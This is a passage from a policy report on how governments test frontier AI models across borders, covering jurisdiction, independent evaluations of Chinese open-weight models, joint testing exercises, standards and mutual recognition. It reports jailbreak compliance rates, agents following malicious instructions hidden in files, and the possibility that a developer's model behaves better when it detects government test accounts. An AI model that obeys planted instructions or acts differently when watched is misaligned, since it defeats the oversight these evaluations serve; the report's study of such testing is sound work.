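South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users, which is a version of the effects doctrine. A foreign company with no address in Korea needs a domestic representative if it is large enough. The ministry's draft decree set the thresholds at total annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about $700 million), AI service revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of a million Korean users a day. The representative submits the company's safety results to the ministry, and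 if the representative breaks the law in doing this work, the company is legally responsible.

The fines for breaching these duties vary widely. A company that ignored South Korea's law would risk at most about $20,000, while the EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Losing access to the market is a more serious threat than either fine, at least for a company that earns money there.

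A government can put pressure on a foreign developer by restricting access to its market, as South Korea did to the Chinese developer DeepSeek under privacy law. In February 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator had DeepSeek's app withdrawn from local app stores because of how the company handled users' data. DeepSeek appointed a local representative, made changes, and brought the app back in April.

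The United States is also a market state for Chinese models. A Just Security article describes a Commerce Department programme that could stop American firms from hosting them. In 2024 the department used the programme to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky because Russian law could force the company to help the country's intelligence services. The department did not need to show that the software worked badly, and it would not need to test a Chinese developer's models to impose a similar ban. But the article argues that published test results would make restrictions more credible to allies and more likely to survive in court.

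### Developers who stay away

These methods work badly against a developer that has nothing to lose in the country. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined it more than €90 million in total. Clearview says EU law does not apply to it, and it is not known to have paid. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it would look into holding the company's directors personally liable, which might affect where they travel.

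When the Italian privacy regulator asked DeepSeek about its handling of data in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. But Italians could still download the model weights that DeepSeek had published.

A government can then turn to the companies between the developer and its users, such as app stores, cloud providers and businesses that build products on the model. The AI Act makes this harder because, as Freshfields notes, its importer and distributor roles exist only for AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, and not for the models they run on.

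A developer can also withdraw from the market or never enter it. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, for example, did not let people or companies based in the EU use the models directly. If a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product for Europeans, the Commission's guidelines treat that second company as the model's provider. The second company would then have to evaluate a model it did not train, without the original developer's records or staff.

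A developer's withdrawal from a market may protect customers there from a bad product, but it does little against large-scale misuse. A criminal can attack a French hospital using a model that nobody sells in France. The EU might be safer if the developer sold the model there and gave the AI Office access than if it stayed away. A market state that makes its tests too burdensome may therefore lose both the product and its only means of examining the model.

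### Testing Chinese models without their developers

A government can test an open-weight model without asking anyone. The American institute, CAISI, has done this repeatedly with Chinese models. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on servers it rented. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and did not use the developers' online services.

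In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work.

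CAISI next tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month of its release, and published the results in December. The model solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%. Kimi K2 Thinking was also much more censored in Chinese than in English.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 is the best example of what an independent test can add. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields, and chose them before seeing the results. It combined the scores using a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where the function σ turns any number into a probability. This puts all the models on one scale, even if they attempted different tasks.

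By this measure, V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures had put it roughly level with models only two months old. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90%, close to GPT-5.5's 96%. But on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, knowingly or not, so a private test is a useful check on their claims. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a fault in its set-up.

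In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the planned release of its weights. They tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. It never turned one into full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average. On UK AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 attack steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

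The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards but left Kimi K3's on, which could have made the Chinese model look weaker. This probably did not matter much, because the safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting the attacks. A more serious limitation is that Moonshot's hosting of the model allowed only a few tests, so the estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based on a single benchmark.

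For open models, such tests can provide much of what a cooperative developer would. The testers have the weights, the developer cannot monitor their work or block publication, and other laboratories can repeat the tests. In these respects, CAISI can examine DeepSeek's models more freely than METR can examine OpenAI's.

Tests from outside cannot replace access before release. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a newer DeepSeek model became the most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, in the week after its release. It processed about 33.6 trillion tokens (pieces of text) there before an independent Chinese evaluator had published its findings. Outside tests also reveal nothing about models a company uses only internally, what its staff have noticed during training, or whether it keeps its promises.

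Closed models are even harder to test, because the tester must use the developer's online service. A developer that recognised the government's accounts could make its model behave better for them than for other customers, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run cleanly only during emissions tests. Results can also differ for innocent reasons. CAISI warns that the Chinese companies' own services might produce different results from the downloaded models, especially in tests of safeguards.

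Standard tests can also miss odd behaviour. According to Just Security, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. It added that companies across the American economy already use Chinese models, often without anyone keeping track.

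A government that tests its rivals' products also has to show that it is being fair. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates". A foreign government could reasonably wonder whether he would have published results favourable to DeepSeek as quickly, even though his enthusiasm does not make the numbers wrong. A former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release and that the department's leaders then held back the results for months. Testing with Britain is a good way to address these doubts, provided that the British can publish independently.

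### Should the home state or the market state test?

The home state has several advantages. It can reach the developer's offices and staff and examine a model before anyone outside the company has used it. It can also deal with internal use, over which market states have little power. A single thorough test would save the developer time and reduce the risk of theft. If 20 governments each demanded a version without safeguards, there would be more copies of a dangerous model to steal.

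A successful developer's home state gets most of the jobs and tax revenue, while much of the harm may occur abroad. That state may also treat foreign users as part of the danger. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the June directive with the American reaction to Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. He recalls that President Obama reassured Americans that one surveillance programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed everyone else. Kerry thinks the directive similarly branded allies as adversaries.

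The directive also caused practical problems for other countries, including Canada, which had no part in the decision. HSF Kramer (2026) describes a lawsuit by Legion, a legal technology company that said its business had suffered because its Canadian teams lost access to Anthropic's models.

Other governments also depend on what the home state chooses to tell them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts the EU's published powers with the American review, which comes first and uses criteria "that no one outside can see". A French minister could not tell from such a review whether the testers had examined the risks that worry France. In September, Washington asked developers to keep their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them.

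A market state with its own power over a developer does not have to rely on the home state's findings. It can test a model in its own language and against its own infrastructure, and it is accountable to the people who bear the risk. But few countries have both the testers and a large enough market to make a developer cooperate. A developer might leave a small country that demanded its own test. The EU at least has the market, though RUSI says AI companies are reluctant to give its AI Office access because the office is also their regulator.

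The best division of jurisdiction probably depends on how the developer will use or release the model. The home state should test models that companies use internally or plan to release as open weights, because market states would act too late. For models that companies sell as a service, it makes sense for the home state to test first, but market states should keep the power to demand the evidence, run further tests and refuse the product. That power is particularly important now because most leading developers are in the United States, where federal law still lets a developer decline the test.

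## How do governments share testing and set common standards?

A government that cannot inspect a developer has to rely on what other governments find. Britain and the United States have tested several models together since 2024, while a wider network of countries has mostly compared testing methods. No government is publicly known to have accepted another's test of a frontier model in place of its own.

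### Britain and the United States

On 1 April 2024, the British and American governments signed a memorandum of understanding on AI testing. They planned to build tests together, exchange staff, and run at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model. According to Jackson, they signed the memorandum to uphold the commitments made at the Bletchley summit.

The first known exchange of results came within three months. The British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared its findings with the American institute, which did not yet have its own agreement with Anthropic. After the American institute reached an agreement, the two institutes tested an upgraded version of that model and then OpenAI's o1, and published joint reports in November and December 2024.

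The o1 report shows what a second tester adds. The US institute gave the model 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 45%, ten percentage points more than the best of the older models used for comparison. The UK institute used 47 challenges, most of them private. o1 solved 36% of those at "apprentice" level, ten percentage points less than the best comparison model. A minister who read only one institute's results could have drawn the opposite conclusion about o1's relative hacking ability from a minister who read only the other's. The institutes used different tasks and set-ups, so their results could differ without either having made a mistake.

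The partnership continued after the change of American president in 2025, and in July 2026 the institutes jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. A foreign rival's model is probably the easiest kind to test together, because neither government has a national company to protect.

### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year.

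CEPA reports that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own institutes. China's absence from the network is unsurprising, given that NIST cites the need to "counter authoritarian influence" when describing the American institute's role in it.

The network has published three joint testing exercises.

| Exercise | Participants | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Singapore, UK, US | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented answers, several languages |
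| First half of 2025 | Singapore, Japan and UK (leading), Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea | Two open-weight models | Harmful requests in ten languages |
| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | The same nine, led by Singapore | One closed and one open model, both unnamed | 156 agent tasks in each of nine languages |
| July 2025, cyber | UK (leading), EU and Australia ran the tests; Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse them | Two open models, both unnamed | 119 hacking challenges from two public benchmarks |

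Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says the second exercise was meant to test whether results change with the language used. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) lists nine languages used besides English: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. For the third exercise, the testers replaced Cantonese and Malay with Hindi.

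The third exercise has the most detailed report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). In the fraud strand, an agent passed if, for example, it refused a harmful task or ignored a malicious instruction hidden in a file. Singapore ran the main tests, and staff in the other countries translated tasks and judged the agents' behaviour in languages they knew. The larger, closed model passed 46% of the time on average, and the smaller one passed 23% of the time.

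Two countries also changed the set-up. France used a different model and rewrote the instructions for the AI models that acted as judges. South Korea varied model size and temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. In its tests, larger models generally behaved more safely, and temperature made no significant difference.

Grading was harder to agree on. Depending on the language, one AI judge's grades differed from the human graders' on 15–36% of tasks, and the other's differed on 23–41%. The humans also disagreed among themselves, for instance about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Canada's chapter puts the larger model's pass rate in English at 57.1%, while France's puts it at 60%.

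The Canadian testers found a more serious problem. The smaller model looked safer in Farsi than in English when an attacker had hidden instructions in a file. But it often failed to use tools that the testers had translated into Farsi, so it probably could not carry out the attack. The testers expected it to become less safe in Farsi as it became more capable. A government that accepted the score without reading the transcripts would have mistaken the model's failure to use the tools for resistance to the attack.

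In the cyber strand, the choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than anything else. Rewording the agents' instructions or removing one of their tools had no significant effect, and doubling their computing allowance produced almost no extra successes. In the detailed results, a higher temperature hurt one model's performance but not the other's, but the closing summary swaps the two models, apparently by mistake.

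The testers also found faults in the tests. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused 4 out of 10 attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of a faulty test environment in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. A low score from a foreign laboratory may therefore be poor evidence of a model's ability unless the laboratory also shares its logs.

These exercises are useful training, especially for a country such as Kenya that could not easily build a testing programme alone. But the participants were studying testing methods, and Seah and colleagues say the test results were not their main focus. None of the exercises is known to have involved an unreleased frontier model. The United States, where most such models come from, is not among the named participants in the second or third exercise, though the cyber strand used the US version of one benchmark.

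### What stops governments from sharing

Secrecy is the most obvious barrier to shared testing. The American review of covered frontier models uses a classified benchmark, so even an allied government may learn only whether a model passed or failed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the National Security Agency both sets this standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, because they already do classified work and take no money from developers. This would take more time and money but give allies a second American opinion, though they would still have to trust it without seeing the test.

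Some secrecy is necessary even between institutes that want to cooperate, because information such as a list of successful jailbreaks would be useful to criminals. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, but withholding weapons-related datasets and details of how testers got past safeguards.

Trade secrets are easier to deal with, because a developer that gives one government a model in confidence can consent to that government passing on the results. Companies planning to merge already sign waivers that let competition authorities in Washington and Brussels share information. An AI company could sign a similar waiver for each model and name the recipients. But it might refuse to name the European Commission, because the Commission could use a bad result as grounds for a fine.

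Export controls are another barrier, because sending a model's weights to a foreign institute may count as an export. The June order against Anthropic made this risk more concrete. CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports that some people claim Anthropic triggered the order by sharing a powerful version of its model with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission, though it says the cause is hotly debated. A developer that believed even part of this account would ask the US government before sharing anything with a foreign tester.

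The last barrier is rivalry, which affects allies too. The American official who defended keeping new models from Britain said one reason was that "they're American companies". A model that finds unknown flaws in software is also valuable to spies, who may want to exploit those flaws before anyone fixes them.

Rivalry between the United States and China is much stronger, but the two governments may still have reason to share some results. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China. No joint test is known to have resulted. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, told CEPA he could imagine governments sharing a warning with China about a model that could help build a biological weapon. A government could send such a warning through an incident channel without revealing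 how it had tested the model.

### Does the American framework restrict access for foreign governments?

The administration has not published the framework's text, so Conner lists whether it bans sharing as an open question. The framework is formally voluntary, so a ban would be hard to enforce. But a company that saw what happened to Anthropic in June might well treat a request as an order.

The best evidence is the White House's September request about the British institute, which was reportedly for a delay rather than a permanent ban. It is unclear whether the request came from a clause in the framework or was a separate decision. The October reversal does not settle this, since officials could have waived a clause for Britain or dropped a separate request. France and Japan therefore cannot tell from the reversal whether developers may give them models early.

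Britain regained access 17 days after the request was first reported, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. It is not publicly known whether Britain has since received Mythos 5.1.

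By 1 December the institute had tested OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, so it again had more access than an ordinary customer. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that access would continue, but said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

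The EU has had less success with the newest models. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos 5 in September, after GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). But the reports of October's reversal concern Britain, and neither Washington nor Brussels is known to have announced a similar one for ENISA.

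### How a standard gains legal force

A technical standard is a document that describes an agreed way of doing something. Most standards are voluntary, and private bodies write many of them. A standard can gain legal force in several ways.

A legislature can make a standard legally binding by referring to it in a statute, or it can let a regulator do so in a rule. American federal agencies have to name a particular edition of the standard and need a new rule to adopt the next one. This is acceptable for fire door standards, but an AI test can become useless within a year.

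European law more often uses a presumption of conformity. The European Commission asks the standards bodies to write a standard. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the matching legal duty, as far as the standard covers it. A company may use another method, but must then show that it is good enough. Following the standard saves effort, so companies have a strong reason to do it, and this gives the committee that writes the standard a lot of influence.

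A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it follows a standard. For example, a 2018 Ohio law gives companies a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme follows a recognised framework, such as NIST's. If the standard is weak, a safe harbour can protect careless companies.

A customer can write a standard into a contract. The contract binds only the two parties, but a large customer such as a government can change an industry's practices by doing this. Hospitals and banks could also require a developer to show them an evaluation done to a named standard.

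### What exists for frontier models

No standard yet tells an evaluator how to determine whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | How an organisation manages AI | Voluntary; companies can get a certificate |
| European standards under the AI Act | Mainly high-risk AI systems | Late; none is known for evaluating frontier models |
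| NIST AI 800-2 | How to run automated benchmark tests | Voluntary guidance |
| The network's best practice document (2026) | How outside evaluators should plan, run and compare tests | Voluntary guidance |

ISO/IEC 42001, from two international standards bodies, is the best-known AI standard and the most likely to mislead. It requires a company to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and review its own performance. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received certification. An auditor can certify a company without measuring what its models can do, so two companies that meet the standard equally well may have models that differ greatly in danger. The standard is still useful, because a developer without clear lines of responsibility is unlikely to act on a bad test result.

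In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, on subjects including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, which was one reason the high-risk rules were postponed. Evaluations of frontier models still rely on the Code of Practice. If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the AI Act lets the Commission write common specifications itself. Companies that followed these would be presumed to comply with the Act, just as if they had followed the standards. This would be quicker, but there would be less of the agreement that makes companies trust a standard.

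The American and international guidance deals more directly with testing. NIST published a draft of AI 800-2 in early 2026, based partly on the American institute's tests. The network completed its first best practice document around the time of a July meeting in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that it builds on the NIST guidance. Evaluators should define the purpose of a test before choosing a benchmark, record the settings that affect a model's output, work repeatedly to get the model's best performance, and keep logs. Following this advice would have prevented some of the faults in the joint exercises. But two evaluators could follow it and still choose different tasks and get different answers, as the institutes did with o1. The network plans to work on guidance for agents next.

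Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, the British institute's free testing framework. Sharing software makes it much easier for one laboratory to repeat another's test, but an error in the software could affect everyone's results.

Some AI executives want a stronger standard-setter. CEPA reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for a forum led by the United States and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports an American standards body. CEPA also warns that companies could face competing tests if every government writes its own. But until evaluators know which methods work, some competition between tests is probably worth the extra burden on developers.

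### Accrediting the testers

Bodies that accredit testers usually work from international standards. ISO/IEC 17025 sets requirements for laboratories, and ISO/IEC 17020 sets them for inspection bodies, such as firms that check whether lifts are safe. Inspection bodies rely more on professional judgement than laboratories do. In AI, a team that tests models on hacking challenges resembles a laboratory, while a team that reviews a company's safeguards and records resembles an inspection body.

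An accreditation body approves a laboratory for particular tests, such as measuring lead in drinking water by a named method. The laboratory has to show that the method measures what it should and estimate the margin of error. It also usually takes part in proficiency tests, in which several laboratories measure the same sample and compare results. A laboratory whose result is far off has to find out why.

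This requires an agreed method or at least a known right answer. Nobody can prepare a model with an exactly known ability to help terrorists, the way a chemist can prepare water with an exact amount of lead in it. ISO/IEC 17025 lets a laboratory use a method it invented, provided that it validates the method. An AI evaluator would find this hard, because the obvious check is whether high scores predict real attacks, which are too rare to provide enough data. The network's exercises resemble proficiency tests, but when the human and AI graders disagreed, there was no reference sample to show who was right.

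Premature accreditation could therefore give a weak test official approval and discourage evaluators from trying a better, unapproved one. The fees and paperwork would also favour large consultancies over small specialist groups, which have done much of the best work.

But an accreditation body could already check things that do not depend on the test method, such as whether an evaluator can protect a model's weights, whether it does business with the developer, whether its test environment actually cuts the model off from the internet, and whether anyone watches the test while it runs. These checks would have addressed several causes of the 2026 accidents. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the British institute help set requirements for testing firms, starting with those that work on critical infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify firms that meet them. This seems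 a good place to begin, as long as customers understand that the certificate does little to show whether a firm's results are right.

### Accepting another government's test

Under mutual recognition, governments agree to accept each other's tests or inspections. The importing country can still apply its own rules to the result. For instance, South Korea could accept a British measurement of a model's hacking ability but set a stricter limit than Britain does.

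Governments already share inspections successfully in medicine. Under an agreement, the United States and the EU rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, so they no longer both need to inspect a factory in Ireland. Before relying on European inspectors, American officials assessed the authority in each EU member state separately. They finished in 2019, two years after the agreement took effect.

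The security of computer products is a closer comparison. Since the late 1990s a group of countries, now about 30, has recognised certificates issued under the Common Criteria, a shared method for evaluating products such as firewalls and smart cards. But they generally recognise only certificates for the lower levels of assurance. When a product needs the most demanding evaluation, governments tend to want their own experts to do it. An AI agreement would probably develop in the same way, with countries recognising each other's routine tests of safeguards but running their own tests of whether a model can help with weapons.

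The main benefits are fewer duplicate tests for developers and better evidence for small countries.

If governments accepted each other's test results, developers might take their models to the most lenient tester in the group. Members could reduce this risk by repeating a sample of each other's tests and expelling a country whose results were consistently too favourable. Results from one country may also not apply in another. The joint exercises found differences between languages, and a British test on a simulated company network may not predict how a model would perform against a Japanese power station. Developers update their models often, so the agreement would have to specify when a foreign test result expires. The most basic objection is that recognition needs agreed methods, which frontier evaluation does not yet have. For now, governments could exchange full results and logs without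 promising to accept each other's conclusions.

### What the 737 MAX did to reliance on the home regulator

For decades, aviation regulators have relied on the regulator in the manufacturer's home country. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness if the standards behind them meet an international minimum. The home regulator does most of the work of approving a new design. Other regulators then "validate" that approval, usually by checking selected points, so Boeing does not have to repeat the whole process in Europe.

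Relying on another country's regulator can fail, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software acted on a faulty sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Foreign regulators had relied on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. A review by American and foreign experts later found that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of what the software did.

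China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash, Britain and the EU followed a day later, and the American regulator, the FAA, did so the day after that. Foreign regulators then became less willing to follow the FAA's lead. The EU's regulator reviewed the redesigned aircraft itself, added conditions, and let it fly in January 2021, two months after the FAA. It also said it would examine future American designs more closely. China did not resume commercial flights of the aircraft until 2023.

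After the 737 MAX grounding, aviation regulators continued to recognize each other's certifications, but with more checking. Europe could ground the plane quickly only because it had the staff and the legal power to act on its own. For AI, the case suggests that a foreign government should ask how much of a home regulator's finding comes from the developer's own tests. It should also keep the staff and the legal power to stop using a model without waiting for the home government.

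Relying on the home regulator is in some ways easier in aviation than in AI. Aviation regulators have agreed test methods and a century of accident reports, and they do not normally keep tests secret from each other. Manufacturers take years to design an aircraft, while AI companies release new models every few months. If reliance on the home regulator can fail in aviation, it is more likely to fail for frontier models.

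### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed that an international organisation certify countries rather than companies. The organisation would agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI, then examine whether each country had adopted rules that met them and was enforcing those rules. Each country's own regulator would continue to test or license its developers.

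Members would enforce the system through trade. They would ban imports of goods that used AI from an uncertified country anywhere in their supply chain, and might also stop exporting specialised chips to that country. Developers there would lose customers abroad, which would give them a reason to press their government for better rules.

Aviation already works partly like this. The FAA assesses whether other countries' regulators meet international standards. When it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add new services to the United States until Mexico regained its rating in 2023. This put pressure on the Mexican regulator without the FAA having to inspect each Mexican aircraft.

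One advantage of the proposal for frontier AI is that international inspectors would mostly review a regulator's work, so they would need less access to model weights and trade secrets than testers do. Another is that national governments would keep control of classified tests.

Its weakest part is the trade ban. Customs officers can identify an aircraft, but they cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a washing machine. Members could make importers declare which models they used, but false declarations would be hard to detect. A ban on direct sales of the model would be more practical, though it could not stop people from downloading open weights.

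A regulator that looks good on paper may still do a poor job of checking a particular product. The United States had scored well in international aviation audits before the 737 MAX crashes. An international AI organisation would therefore need to repeat some of a regulator's tests as well as read its rules, which would again raise the problem of access to secrets. The proposal also leaves out military AI, although a military model could do as much damage as a commercial one.

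The political difficulty is greater still. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and a certificate would mean little if either country refused to take part. Other countries would find it very expensive to ban products made with American AI, so they could hardly threaten the United States with exclusion. In September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "single set of global principles and standards", according to Business Standard, and Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". A smaller group of countries could start by certifying one another's institutes, as American officials did with European drug inspectors, and accept evidence only from those that pass.
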